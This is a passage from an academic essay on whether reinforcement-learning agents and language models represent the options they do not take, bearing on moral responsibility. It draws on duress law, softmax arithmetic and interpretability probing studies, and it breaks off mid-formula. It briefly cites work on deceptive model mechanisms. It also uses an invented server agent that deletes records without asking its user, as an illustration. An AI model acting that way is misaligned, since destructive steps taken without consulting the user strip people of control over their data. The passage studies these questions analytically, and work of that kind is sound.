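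The Canadian test and the one in *Johnson* are closer to capacitarianism, because jurors must consider what a person in the defendant's position could fairly have been expected to do. But jurors judge the defendant by the capacities of a reasonable person, which she may not have. In *R v Bowen* (1996), a man with an IQ of 68 said he had obtained goods by deception because two men had threatened to petrol-bomb his home. The English Court of Appeal held that his low intelligence, which fell short of a mental impairment, was irrelevant to how a reasonable person would have responded. If he was too slow to think of a safe way to get help, a capacitarian could excuse him, and so could someone who accepts the awareness condition, but English law does not excuse him on that ground.

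Judges also have reasons to be strict that have little to do with blame. In *Hudson and Taylor*, the Court of Appeal quoted the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who feared that criminals could "confer impunity upon their agents" by threatening them. A defendant can also easily say that going to the police never crossed her mind, which is hard to disprove. Requiring reasonable grounds makes such a claim less useful to liars, but it also leads courts to convict some people who are telling the truth.

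But the burden of proof favours the defendant. Johnson's jury could reject her defence at that point only if they were *sure* she had an opportunity that a reasonable person would have taken. Someone who saw a safe way out and ignored it may be acquitted because the jurors can't be sure that it existed or was safe.

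## Does a trained policy's action distribution represent its options?

Jurors have to infer what a defendant thought she could do from what she says and what a sensible person would have noticed. With a trained policy this may seem unnecessary, because its action distribution assigns a probability to every action. Suppose the delivery robot at the junction now has a policy that gives turning left through the park a probability of 0.73, turning right along the main road 0.27, and driving down a flight of steps almost zero. The robot turns left. Because the policy also assigned a probability to the right turn, it is natural to say that the robot was aware of an alternative and chose not to take it.

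There is a good case that a trained policy's action distribution represents its options. The probability of the right turn affects what the robot does, since without it the robot would almost certainly turn left. That probability also changes with the situation. For example, a policy with enough training near roadworks will lower it when the camera detects barriers. And if a printout of Ruth's thoughts had listed the safer drug at 0.27, nobody would call her unaware of it. Whether the robot is aware of the right turn in the same way depends on what its 0.27 represents.

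### Where the numbers come from

The network first computes a score for each action, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of action $i$, and $T$ is a positive number called the temperature, the probability of the action is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, and none of them is exactly zero. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one evens them out.

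In some agents the scores are action values, estimates of the total reward that will follow each action. Suppose the left turn has a value of 1.0, the right turn 0.9 and the steps −2.0, and the temperature is 0.1. Dividing by the temperature gives 10, 9 and −20. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, $e^{9}$ about 8,103 and $e^{-20}$ about two billionths, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.27 and roughly 7 in 100 trillion. Anyone who knows how this robot works can infer from these probabilities that the left turn's value is 0.1 higher than the right's, because at this temperature a difference of 0.1 makes the left turn about 2.7 times as likely.

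However, the action probabilities determine only the differences between the values. Values of −99.0, −99.1 and −102.0 would give the same three probabilities, so a robot facing three disasters would have the same action distribution as one with two good routes. This matters if moral responsibility requires that the agent was aware of a *permissible* alternative.

Other agents learn without action values. A plain policy-gradient method adjusts the scores directly, making an action more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one. When the robot takes action $a$ and gets reward $r$, the scores change (at a temperature of 1) as follows:

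$$z_a \leftarrow z_a+\alpha(r-b)(1-p_a),\qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i-\alpha(r-b)\,p_i\ \text{ for every other action } i.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and $b$ is a baseline, the average reward on earlier trips.

Suppose the two routes are equally good, and each always earns a reward of 1. Both scores start at 0, and the designers have set the score for the steps at −30, which makes the probability of taking them negligible, so each route has a probability of 0.5. The learning rate is 1, and the baseline is 0 because there have been no trips yet. On the first trip the robot happens to go left. The score for the left turn rises by 1 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the score for the right turn falls by 0.5. The scores are now 1 apart, so the probabilities are 0.73 for left and 0.27 for right.

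The average reward is now 1, so $r-b$ is zero on every later trip, whichever way the robot goes, and the probabilities stay at 0.73 and 0.27. If the robot had gone right on the first trip, they would be reversed. A learning rate of 1 is large, but a learner without a baseline can drift to the same split in many small steps, because its updates don't, on average, move it back towards an even split.

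So the 0.27 reflects a lower estimate of the right turn's value in one robot and an accident of the first trip in the other. Some training methods add a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. This makes two equally good actions end up equally likely, so the probabilities do reflect how good the actions are. But an observer has to know how the robot learned before interpreting its probabilities.

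### What would count as representing an option?

Philosophers have long asked how a state inside a brain or a machine can be about something outside it. According to Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), what a representation is about must depend somehow on how inputs produce it, how it interacts with other representations and what behaviour results. Most work on this question does not discuss options, but it suggests four tests for whether an agent represents one.

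- *It concerns what the agent can do.* Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from a theory by Fred Dretske, who requires an internal state that goes with some feature of the environment. A bird that learns to eat red pellets has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in front of it. For an option, the relevant feature is that a course of action is open to this agent now.
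- *It can be mistaken.* Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, quotes Dretske's remark that what matters is "the power to misrepresent, the capacity to get things wrong".
- *It is tied to expected results.* Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, argue that the representations in reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards, stand for the estimated outcomes of actions. They are not descriptions of how things are.
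- *It helps to cause the choice.* The bird's visual state makes it peck, and learning set up that link because the state goes with pellets.

The requirement that a representation can be mistaken is controversial. Shea relies on the idea that misrepresentation explains failure. Delusions, for example, disrupt patients' lives partly because the patients get the world so wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the requirement, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. But the requirement is hard to drop for options. Fred wrongly thinks he can resist a cigarette, and Locke's man does not know that his door is locked. Both believe they have options that they lack, and a test that could not describe such mistakes would miss much of the philosophical dispute.

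### Policies that store no values

The robot trained by policy gradient meets only one of these requirements clearly. The score for the right turn helps to cause the choice, because raising it makes a right turn more likely and a left turn less likely. The score is tied to results only because rewards shaped it during training, and nothing in the output represents the reward that a right turn would bring today.

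Butlin imagines an engineer who records what a trained policy does in every situation, then trains a second network to copy it by showing it the correct output for each input. The two networks have the same action distribution in every situation. Butlin counts the original as an agent, even after its training has stopped, because its outputs come from a learning process that was sensitive to their later effects. He denies that the copy is an agent. If he is right, we cannot tell from a system's action distribution whether it is an agent, let alone what options it represents.

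It is also unclear what would make the 0.27 probability of turning right false. If the robot turns right into a flooded underpass, its policy has worked badly, and a view like Shea's, on which learning can give parts of a system a function, can count that as a malfunction. But the probability is more like an order than a statement, so it can lead to a bad action without being false.

A chance of acting differently also doesn't show that an agent is aware of an alternative. In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada imagines an agent that takes the recommended action with some fixed probability and the alternative the rest of the time. He remarks that the randomness only makes the agent more unpredictable. Sripada is asking whether such an agent can be responsible for what it does, but his remark applies to awareness too, since a thermostat that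 sometimes acted at random would still be unaware of its options.

### Agents that estimate the worth of their actions

Agents with action values do better. The best-known way of learning them is Q-learning, which corrects an estimate each time the agent acts. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $R$ and arrives in state $s'$, the new estimate is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right],$$

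where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot's estimate for the right turn is 0.5. The turn brings no reward itself but leads to another junction, where the best action has a value of 1.0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, the bracket is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the estimate rises to 0.7. After enough trips it settles at 0.9. In this way, as Butlin explains, credit for a reward passes back to the earlier actions that made it possible.

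The agent's behaviour can hide these values. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes a basic rule on which the agent takes the highest-value action most of the time and a random action otherwise. If the robot acts at random a tenth of the time, it turns left 93.3 per cent of the time, and it takes the right turn and the steps 3.3 per cent of the time each. A good route and a bad fall therefore have the same probability, although their values clearly differ.

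The value of 0.9 for the right turn is by definition a prediction of results, so it can be wrong, for example if a bridge has collapsed since training. It also helps cause the choice, since raising it to 1.1 would make the robot turn right. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk on whether machines could have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, Butlin compares the action values of a network that learned to play Atari games to feelings of motivation. These values come at the end of the network's evaluation and do not feed into further reasoning, which makes them a limited kind of representation, though a person who feels drawn to two things at once also has some awareness of both.

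It is much less clear that action values represent what the agent *can* do. Suppose the main road is closed, and a robot that tries to turn right stays where it is. It gets no reward, but it can then turn left, which is worth 1.0. Q-learning therefore gives the attempt to turn right a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, the same value the open road had in the previous example. Since a slightly slower route and no route at all can have the same value, we cannot tell from the 0.9 whether the robot was aware that it could have gone right.

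### Agents that look ahead

An agent that searches a model of its surroundings can tell the two cases apart. Butlin describes a method called R-Max, which keeps one table of where each action leads in each state and another of the rewards. It works out what would follow from every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first step of the best one. If the road is closed, the first table records that trying to turn right leaves the robot at the same junction, and if the road is open, it records a different junction. Either entry can be out of date, and each concerns a result and affects which way the robot goes, so this agent meets all four requirements.

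Rusanen and colleagues point out that planners of this kind can also estimate the success of options they have not tried, which a plain policy cannot do. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, uses a network to evaluate possible future positions, and these evaluations affect the probability of the moves expected to lead to them.

Planners can also miss options. Rusanen and colleagues stress that the model represents the algorithm's artificial environment, which need only correspond well enough to the real one. If the city builds a footbridge and the robot's table has no entry for it, the robot is as unaware of the footbridge as Ruth was of the safer drug.

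*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent as something that can model what would happen if it acted in various ways. On that definition, every agent represents some of its options. Butlin's broader definition includes agents that use Monte Carlo control, which plays through many whole episodes and averages the total reward that followed each action, without representing which state the action led to. On his view, a system can be an agent while representing little or nothing about where its options lead, so deciding whether a robot is an agent does not settle whether it meets the awareness-of-alternatives condition.

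Even the planner may not meet that condition. Dretske was willing to say that his bird "believes" there are red pellets in front of it, but Shea sets beliefs and desires aside as harder cases. The planner's tables also contain rewards, which are whatever numbers the designers chose. A robot might represent waiting for a pedestrian to cross as an option with a reward of −0.5 without representing it as the permissible thing to do.

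### Masks and affordances

Designers often handle unavailable actions separately. In action masking, software replaces the score of each invalid action with a huge negative number before the softmax, so its probability is practically zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that the resulting updates are still proper policy gradients and that the method works well as the number of invalid actions grows. The common alternative, penalizing each invalid attempt, worked poorly as that number grew, and agents trained that way sometimes struggled to find even their first reward.

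A mask supplies the information about availability that the scores lack, but the robot need not have learned it. It may come from a database of road closures. Dretske would not count such a mask as a representation, because he thinks the link between an internal state and behaviour must come from learning. Butlin reports that Daniel Dennett objected to this requirement, asking why evolution or design should not do as well. Dennett's objection seems a good one for options, since Ruth would have known about the safer drug if she had read about it on a list that somebody else wrote. But most masks are less informative than Ruth's list. They remove actions without indicating why, and they show only that the remaining actions are possible, not where they lead.

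An agent trained without a mask has to learn from experience which actions are available, and it can get this wrong. Suppose the robot practises at hundreds of junctions where turning right is impossible, and training lowers the score for right turns each time. Because the same network handles every junction, the score also falls at junctions the robot has never visited, including one where the right turn is open and is the best route. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) finds that this suppression of valid actions at unvisited states is exponential. An action may therefore have a tiny probability because the agent has never encountered that option, rather than because it has weighed the option and found it poor.

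A more flexible approach is to learn which actions are available. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal to do, as a chair offers a place to sit. In a robot, a learned affordance is a prediction of which actions will work in its current situation, and a learned mask uses such predictions to shorten the list of actions. These predictions concern what the agent can do, and they can be wrong in both directions. A robot that wrongly masks an open road resembles Fanny, who thinks she can't resist a cigarette but could. One that leaves a closed road on the list resembles Fred. Fanny's mistake is harder to correct, because a robot that never tries an action never finds out that it would have worked. An affordance alone doesn't predict where the action leads, so the robot also needs values or a model before it represents the action as an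 option worth taking.

### Tokens and acts

The question is harder for language models, because their output distribution covers tokens (words and word fragments) rather than actions. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every sequence of tokens, unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones. A command of 20 tokens that each have a probability of one in a thousand has a probability of $10^{-60}$, and so might a string of gibberish. If any positive probability counted as awareness, a language-model agent would be aware of every course of action that anybody could type, and the awareness condition would never excuse the agent.

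A token is also not an act. Suppose an agent that manages a server has to free some disk space. It might delete old records, move them to an archive or ask its user first. Its reply could begin with "I", "Let" or "First", but none of these words is itself one of those acts. To estimate the probability of an act, one has to sample many continuations from each opening and group them by what the agent ends up doing. Here are invented figures for 30 continuations from each opening.

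| First word | Probability | Delete | Ask first | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.6 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| "Let" | 0.3 | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| "First" | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Deleting has a probability of 0.6 × 24/30 + 0.3 × 3/30 = 0.51, asking first 0.39 and archiving 0.10. These figures can't be calculated from the probabilities of the opening words alone.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They went token by token through a text written by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. At each point they considered up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second language model extracted the final answer from every continuation, which let the researchers track how the mix of answers changed as the text grew.

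The mix of answers could change suddenly. In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, led until the 34th token. The text then named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and from there the continuations converged on her. In an arithmetic problem, the leading answer was 3,528 dollars if a certain token was an opening bracket and 504 dollars if it was the word "by". In most of the texts analysed, across seven kinds of task, there was a more than 80 per cent chance that at least one token would sharply shift the likely answers.

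These were answers to questions and endings to stories, and the method is harder to use for acts. A multiple-choice question comes with its categories, but nothing settles whether deleting last year's records and deleting all of them are one option or two. Aronowitz makes a similar point about people. Someone planning tomorrow can ask "should I work or relax?" or "should I stay home or go somewhere?", and these questions divide the same possible days differently. She credits Johanna Thoma with observing that we cannot infer a person's preferences from her choices without assuming what she identifies as her options. Researchers choose the categories in the resampling method, so the results do not show that the model divides its possible acts in the same way.

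The method can also miss rare acts. If an agent asks its user in one case out of a thousand, 300 samples have only about a 26 per cent chance of including such a case. One analysis takes roughly a million tokens, which is practical for short answers but much less so for an agent that works for hours, where each continuation would need its own copy of the server.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret how strongly the continuations favour an answer as the model's degree of belief in it. Whether or not that is right for answers, it is doubtful for acts. An observer computes the 0.39 for asking first from 90 runs, only one of which the agent would carry out. If the estimate is poor, the observer is mistaken, not the model. The figure does not influence what the agent does, and it includes no information about what asking would lead to. Similarly, the fact that Vera would not have walked down the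 corridor for the safer drug tells us about her character but not about what she had in mind.

The text an agent writes before it acts looks more promising. If it writes "I could move these to the archive, but that would free less space", the sentence describes something the agent might do and what would result, and it is false if the server has no archive. To test whether the sentence affects the choice, a researcher could remove it, resample continuations with and without it, and compare how often the agent deletes the records. If the rates are the same, the sentence played no part in the choice, even if it looks like deliberation.

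In 2022, Butlin argued that models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because during training their outputs have no effect on their later inputs. He allowed that a model might become an agent if it learned from sequences of its own outputs, and developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. Such a model may well have learned to take account of the results of its outputs. It may also represent an option in its hidden states without writing it down, and then reading its text or sampling any number of continuations would not be enough to find that option.

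## Do language models encode the paths they do not take?

Suppose the agent that manages the server deletes the old records, and its text never mentions the archive. The simplest test is to ask the agent whether it had represented archiving as an option, but the model would compute its reply from text that now includes the question, so the reply would come from a later internal state than the one that led to the deletion. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates the problem with a game in which a language model is supposed to think of a secret number. Suppose the software always takes the most probable token until the user asks for the number, then samples at random. Different runs can reveal different numbers, although the model's internal state was the same in every run until the user asked, so the differences between the replies do not reflect earlier choices.

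Researchers therefore try to examine the internal state directly. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers (5,376 in Gemma-4-31B, a Google model), called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as its input. The final layer's hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token.

### What a probe can read

A probe is a small model trained to extract one piece of information from hidden states. To build one for the server agent, researchers would record its hidden states on many servers, some with an archive and some without, and train the probe to distinguish the two groups. If the probe is accurate on servers left out of its training, the information is decodable, which means only that the right tool can recover it.

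Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) examined a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They recovered the position of the pieces from its hidden states, and altered those states to test whether the position affected the model's output. But Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that representing the current board is different from representing the positions that unselected moves would lead to. Chess players can work out every legal move from the current position and still often miss the winning one.

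Probes can also find too much. The text a model has read determines its hidden states, so a powerful enough probe may recover almost anything that follows from that text. If the prompt lists the server's folders, a probe may well find the archive in the hidden states, but anybody could find it by reading the prompt. A probe's score therefore means little without a comparison to what can be predicted from the text alone.

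### Two readings at once

The phrase "After the politician signed the bill" is ambiguous. It can continue with a comma, if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was", if "the bill" begins a new clause. A language model gives both continuations some probability, but that doesn't show that it represents both readings, just as the robot's 0.27 didn't show that it had considered turning right.

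Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for competing readings of ambiguous phrases inside Pythia-70m, a very small model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses hidden states as thousands of features, nearly all of them inactive at any moment, which makes the active ones easier to interpret. Some features were active on the objects of verbs, and others on the subjects of clauses. When the model processed ambiguous phrases, more than half of the features identified for each reading were active. Separate probes for grammatical structure gave both readings some probability at every layer except the last.

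Hanna and Mueller then changed the features to test their effect on the output. Turning the subject features up and the object features off at the word "bill" reversed the model's usual preference for the comma. Doing the same to an equal number of random features changed nothing. So the features for the readings help determine the next word. However, the evidence comes from 48 sentences of two kinds, and the features they identified account for only part of the model's behaviour.

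They also asked a larger model, Gemma-2-2b, questions about these sentences, for example whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled". The model answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly for one kind of sentence and 71 per cent for the other, but changing the features for the two readings, which had helped to determine the next word, hardly affected its answers. This is another reason not to rely on asking the agent afterwards.

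Hanna and Mueller leave open whether these models represent the two readings as mutually exclusive. This matters for awareness of alternatives because an agent could have "delete" and "archive" active at the same time without representing archiving as something to do instead of deleting.

### Predicting and steering the answer

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's hidden states encode how likely it is to reach each answer still open to it. They studied Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and prompted it to think step by step. They estimated these probabilities at each token with the resampling method of Bigelow and colleagues, which generates many continuations and counts how often each answer appears.

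In one question, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10 per cent profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The book cost 25, so the correct answer is a 3 per cent profit. The model worked out the cost correctly, but the 114th token of its answer was "loss", and it then gave a 3 per cent loss as its answer. At that token, the mix of likely answers shifted sharply away from the correct one.

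The researchers then tried to steer the model's answer by changing its hidden states. They collected 500 texts that ended in a 3 per cent profit and 500 that ended in something else, averaged the hidden states in each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Starting at a given token, they added this difference to the hidden states and generated ten continuations. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well before the word "loss" but almost never worked after it. Across four questions, steering tended to succeed more often when the model was more likely to reach the target answer without it. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation averaged 0.64 (1 would be a perfect correlation) and was 0.57 for the book question.

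Zur and colleagues suggest that steering works best while alternative paths are still available to the model. This is plausible, but their result also has a simpler explanation. Once the text contains the word "loss", most sensible continuations end in a loss, so steering would fail at that point even if the model had never encoded the other answer. The steering vector also comes mostly from late in the texts, where the final answer had probably already appeared, so adding it may insert the answer into the hidden states rather than bring out one that was already there.

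Their second experiment is more direct. For ten algebra questions, they trained a probe to predict the mix of answers from the hidden state at a single token. On their error measure, where zero is an exact match, always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85 and the probe gave 0.11.

To see how much came from the text alone, they trained a second probe on the hidden states of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, as it read what Llama had written. Its error was 0.19, so about nine-tenths of the improvement over the simple bet was available to a model that only read the text. The rest may be information about where Llama in particular was heading, or Gemma may represent algebra a little less well. The task was also easier because the test used new positions in the text rather than new questions, and the mix of answers often changes little from one token to the next.

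Even a perfect prediction of this kind would not show that the model is aware of its alternatives. Similarly, Black can predict from Jones's twitch that Jones will murder Smith, even though the twitch is not a thought about sparing Smith.

### An unused path and a decoy

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tested for a particular unused option. They trained small models of the GPT-3 design on millions of path-finding puzzles. Each puzzle lists the connections between numbered points in random order, and the model has to write a path from point 1 to point 2. Here is a small puzzle of the same kind:

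5–2, 1–9, 4–6, 3–7, 9–5, 1–4, 7–2, 6–8, 1–3

The paths 1, 9, 5, 2 and 1, 3, 7, 2 are both correct, while 1, 4, 6, 8 is a decoy that never reaches point 2. If the model writes the first path, do its hidden states from before the answer also contain information about the other correct path?

A probe could give a misleading answer, because the hidden states contain the list of connections and the probe might learn to solve the puzzle by itself. The researchers therefore measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They first compressed the hidden states for each puzzle, which for a short puzzle are nearly 600,000 numbers, into one of 256 codes. They also compressed the short paths into codes. Then they counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed

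$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a}\sum_{b}p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the proportion of puzzles with hidden-state code $a$ and path code $b$, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the proportions with each code separately.

Suppose there are only two hidden-state codes, 1 and 2, and two path codes, X and Y, with both codes of each kind equally common. If 1 always goes with X and 2 with Y, the mutual information is 1 bit, and each code determines the other. If the codes are paired at random, the mutual information is 0. If the pairing holds in three-quarters of puzzles, it is about 0.19 bits.

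The hidden states carry some information about every path, since all the connections are in the prompt. So the researchers divided the amount of information about the unused correct path by the amount about the decoy, using only puzzles that the model had solved. A ratio above 1 means that the hidden states contain more information about the unused path than about the decoy. Some of the models were trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, and others learned to predict several tokens ahead.

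| Training | Ratio, short paths | Puzzles solved | Ratio, long paths | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

Every ratio is above 1, so these models did carry extra information about the correct path that they didn't write. The size of the ratios is harder to interpret, because a large ratio can come from a weak connection. In the two-code example, if the hidden-state code matched the unused path in 75 per cent of puzzles and the decoy in 60 per cent, the figures would be 0.19 and 0.03 bits and the ratio about 6.5. The ratios fall from short paths to long ones, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used one code for each whole short path but averaged over the individual points of long ones.

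Mutual information is a property of the whole collection of puzzles, so it cannot show whether the model encoded the other path in any particular puzzle. Someone who learns that nurses on Ruth's ward usually know about the safer drug still doesn't know whether Ruth does. The awareness-of-alternatives condition applies to one agent and one act, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say their method gives insight only on average.

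It is also unclear why the hidden states contained information about the unused path. On short paths, they contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which the researchers compare to working backwards from the goal. A model that does this might mark every point that leads to point 2. Both correct paths would then stand out from the decoy, and the information about the unused path would be a by-product of finding the other one, even if the model never compared the two. The result may also not carry over to other kinds of text. When the same researchers trained models on an artificial grammar, the information about upcoming tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial level by ten tokens ahead.

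### A probe that failed

Sion tested a much larger model, Gemma-4-31B, which had not been trained specially for the task. The model reads rules describing two branches, A and B, with rewards at the ends, and has to answer "A" or "B". Sion examined whether, when the model answers "A", its hidden states just before the answer contain the steps along B.

Gemma chose correctly in all 60 of the simpler puzzles and in 48 of 60 harder ones. Sion also tried three other models, but they chose little better than chance, so there was no point in testing them further. Sion preregistered the method and the criterion for success, fixing both before opening the test data. The probe had to identify the second stop on the unchosen branch from six candidates. Puzzles were scored in related pairs, and a pair counted only if the probe was right in both. Random guessing would succeed in 1 pair out of 36, or 0.028.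 The probe scored 0.020 on 293 pairs. A simple method that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but no hidden states, scored 0.195.

Further tests on other data showed that the probe also failed to identify the first stop on the *chosen* branch, which is printed in the prompt. Its failure to find the unchosen path is therefore very weak evidence that the model does not encode that path. The probe failed because it represented each candidate by the fixed numbers that stand for its label before the model has read anything. When Sion instead used the hidden states from the point where the model reads each label, in about 0.69 of pairs the probe correctly identified the unchosen stop in both puzzles.

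A flaw in the puzzles makes this result hard to interpret. Only two labels appear at the second stop, one on each branch, so a probe that identifies the label on the chosen branch can get the other by elimination, even if the model encodes nothing about the unchosen branch. A method that found the chosen stop and then named the other one scored 0.818, better than the probe. The probe's score might therefore have come entirely from information about the path the model took.

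Sion redesigned the puzzles to rule this out. The unchosen branch now splits in two, with one side leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Each puzzle has a twin in which the reward and the dead end swap places, while the model's choice and the chosen branch stay the same. The labels come before the rules that differ, so the hidden states at the labels are identical in both puzzles. A method that uses only the choice and the labels must therefore give the same answer for both, which is right for one and wrong for the other, and so it scores 0.5.

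Sion scored each puzzle separately against a chance level of 0.5. The original plan was to count pairs of twin puzzles in which both answers were right and to treat 0.25 as chance. But the correct answer always changes between twins, so a guesser who always changes his answer gets both right half the time. Sion corrected this before recording the model's hidden states.

The first probe for the new puzzles scored 0.479, but it also did badly at naming the first stop on the chosen branch, so Sion treated the result as inconclusive. With more training data, the probe named that stop from twelve candidates with an accuracy of 0.886 and identified the continuation of the chosen branch with an accuracy of 0.756, but it scored 0.521 on the unchosen branch. A probe with no information would do at least that well about 18 per cent of the time (p = 0.18), so this is not good evidence that the probe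 had found anything about the unchosen branch.

The result doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because the probe might still miss it in a form that the checks didn't cover. If the probe's true advantage over chance were only about 0.02, a further test on some 600 groups of related puzzles would have had roughly a 35 per cent chance of detecting it. Sion decided not to run one. When the rules that differ came *before* the labels, the probe scored 0.703. In that order, the hidden states at the labels can already reflect where each label leads. Sion calls all the results from the redesigned puzzles exploratory because no sealed test followed them.

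Sion's result does not contradict the path-finding study. The small models in that study were trained millions of times on one kind of puzzle, whereas Gemma is a general model. In the path-finding puzzles, the unused path was as good as the one the model wrote, while Sion analysed only puzzles in which the model had chosen the better branch. A model may be able to reject a worse branch without keeping track of the steps along it. The equally good path is more relevant to the awareness condition, which requires the agent to have passed over something acceptable.

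### Decodable, computed and used

Sion distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that information about an unchosen option can be decoded from the model's hidden states. The second is that the model computed where that option would lead at the time of choosing. This excludes cases where the model only stored a general association in training, or where the probe derived the outcome itself. The third is that the information affected the choice.

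| Model | Decodable | Worked out at the time | Used in choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | Both readings of an ambiguous phrase | Partly traced | Yes, for the next word |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Mix of likely final answers | Not tested | Unclear: steering changed the answers |
| Small path-finding models | Unused correct path, on average | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemma-4-31B | Unchosen branch, only when the differing rules came first | Not tested | Not tested |

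The strongest evidence comes from Pythia-70m, but it concerns the least relevant kind of alternative. Hanna and Mueller traced how the model's features for single words feed into its features for each of two readings of a phrase, and showed that these affect the next word the model predicts. The readings are ways of understanding the phrase, not courses of action with results.

An experiment on rats best illustrates what the second claim would involve. Sion describes a 2007 study in which Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded brain cells that respond to a rat's location. When a rat paused at a difficult junction in a maze, the cells' activity represented places ahead of it, sometimes down one path and then down another. A comparable finding in a language model would need evidence of a process, such as internal changes that grow as the choice requires more search. Comparing one layer with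 the next isn't enough, because layers are stages of a calculation, not moments at which the model considers one path and then another.

Testing the third claim requires an intervention. Researchers could remove the information about the archive from the server agent's hidden states, as they can from its text, and see whether the agent deletes the records more or less often. If the rate doesn't change, the information fails the test of helping to cause the choice. But a change would not settle the matter, because the agent might use the information only to avoid writing over the archive, just as Shasta may have used her information about the hard shoulder only to stay off it.

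A person can be aware of an option that has no influence on her, as Shasta was on the dispositionalist view, so requiring that the information affect the choice in every case would be too strict. But Shasta can tell a passenger that she knows she could pull over, and people have good reasons to believe such answers. With a language model, an effect on the choice is some of the best evidence that the information comes from the model rather than from the probe.

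The prompts for the path-finding puzzles and for Sion's also included all the options. The server agent's prompt might contain nothing about an archive, so the agent would have to come up with that option itself. Researchers can only train a probe to detect an option that they have already thought of.

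## Can a language-model agent know of an option and still overlook it?

Suppose the agent that manages the server reads a note early in its work saying that old records can go to an archive. Forty steps later it needs disk space and deletes the records, and its text never mentions the archive. Shasta drove past the rest areas in much the same way. She knew that she could pull over, but her belief was dispositional, not occurrent, meaning that she held it but wasn't thinking of it at the time.

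In a language-model agent, the closest counterparts to these two kinds of belief are the answers it would give if asked, the information active in its hidden states, and the reasoning it writes before it acts. These can conflict, and none corresponds exactly to anything in Shasta's case.

### Asking a copy of the agent

Researchers can easily save an agent's text just before the deletion, let one copy carry on, and ask another whether there is anything else it could do. Nobody can go back to Shasta's last minutes awake and ask her the same question. The second copy's answer is poor evidence of what the agent had in mind when it deleted the records, but it is the right kind of evidence for a dispositional belief, which is one a person would call up if prompted.

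As with Ruth, the question must not suggest an answer. If researchers ask "Could you have used the archive?", a model may say yes even if the server has no archive.

An agent's knowledge of an option can come from its context, the text the model is currently working from, or from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Suppose an agent has to free disk space on a server. An agent that has read a note about the server's archive knows about that archive, while one that knows only that servers often have archives can only guess that there might be one. A large model has read about nearly every way of freeing disk space, so if general knowledge counted as awareness, it would almost never be unaware of an option.

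A model that reasons at length before answering can work out options it had never represented, which is closer to discovering them than to remembering them. Requiring a short, immediate answer would reduce this problem.

### A workspace inside Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined which of its internal contents a model can put into words. They drew on the global workspace theory of consciousness, on which Levy also relies. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes consciously accessible thoughts as those that people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues looked for contents that a model could use in these ways and took no position on whether a model feels anything. Most of their experiments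 used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a hidden state would alter what the model goes on to write. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's hidden state at the same or a later token, they compute

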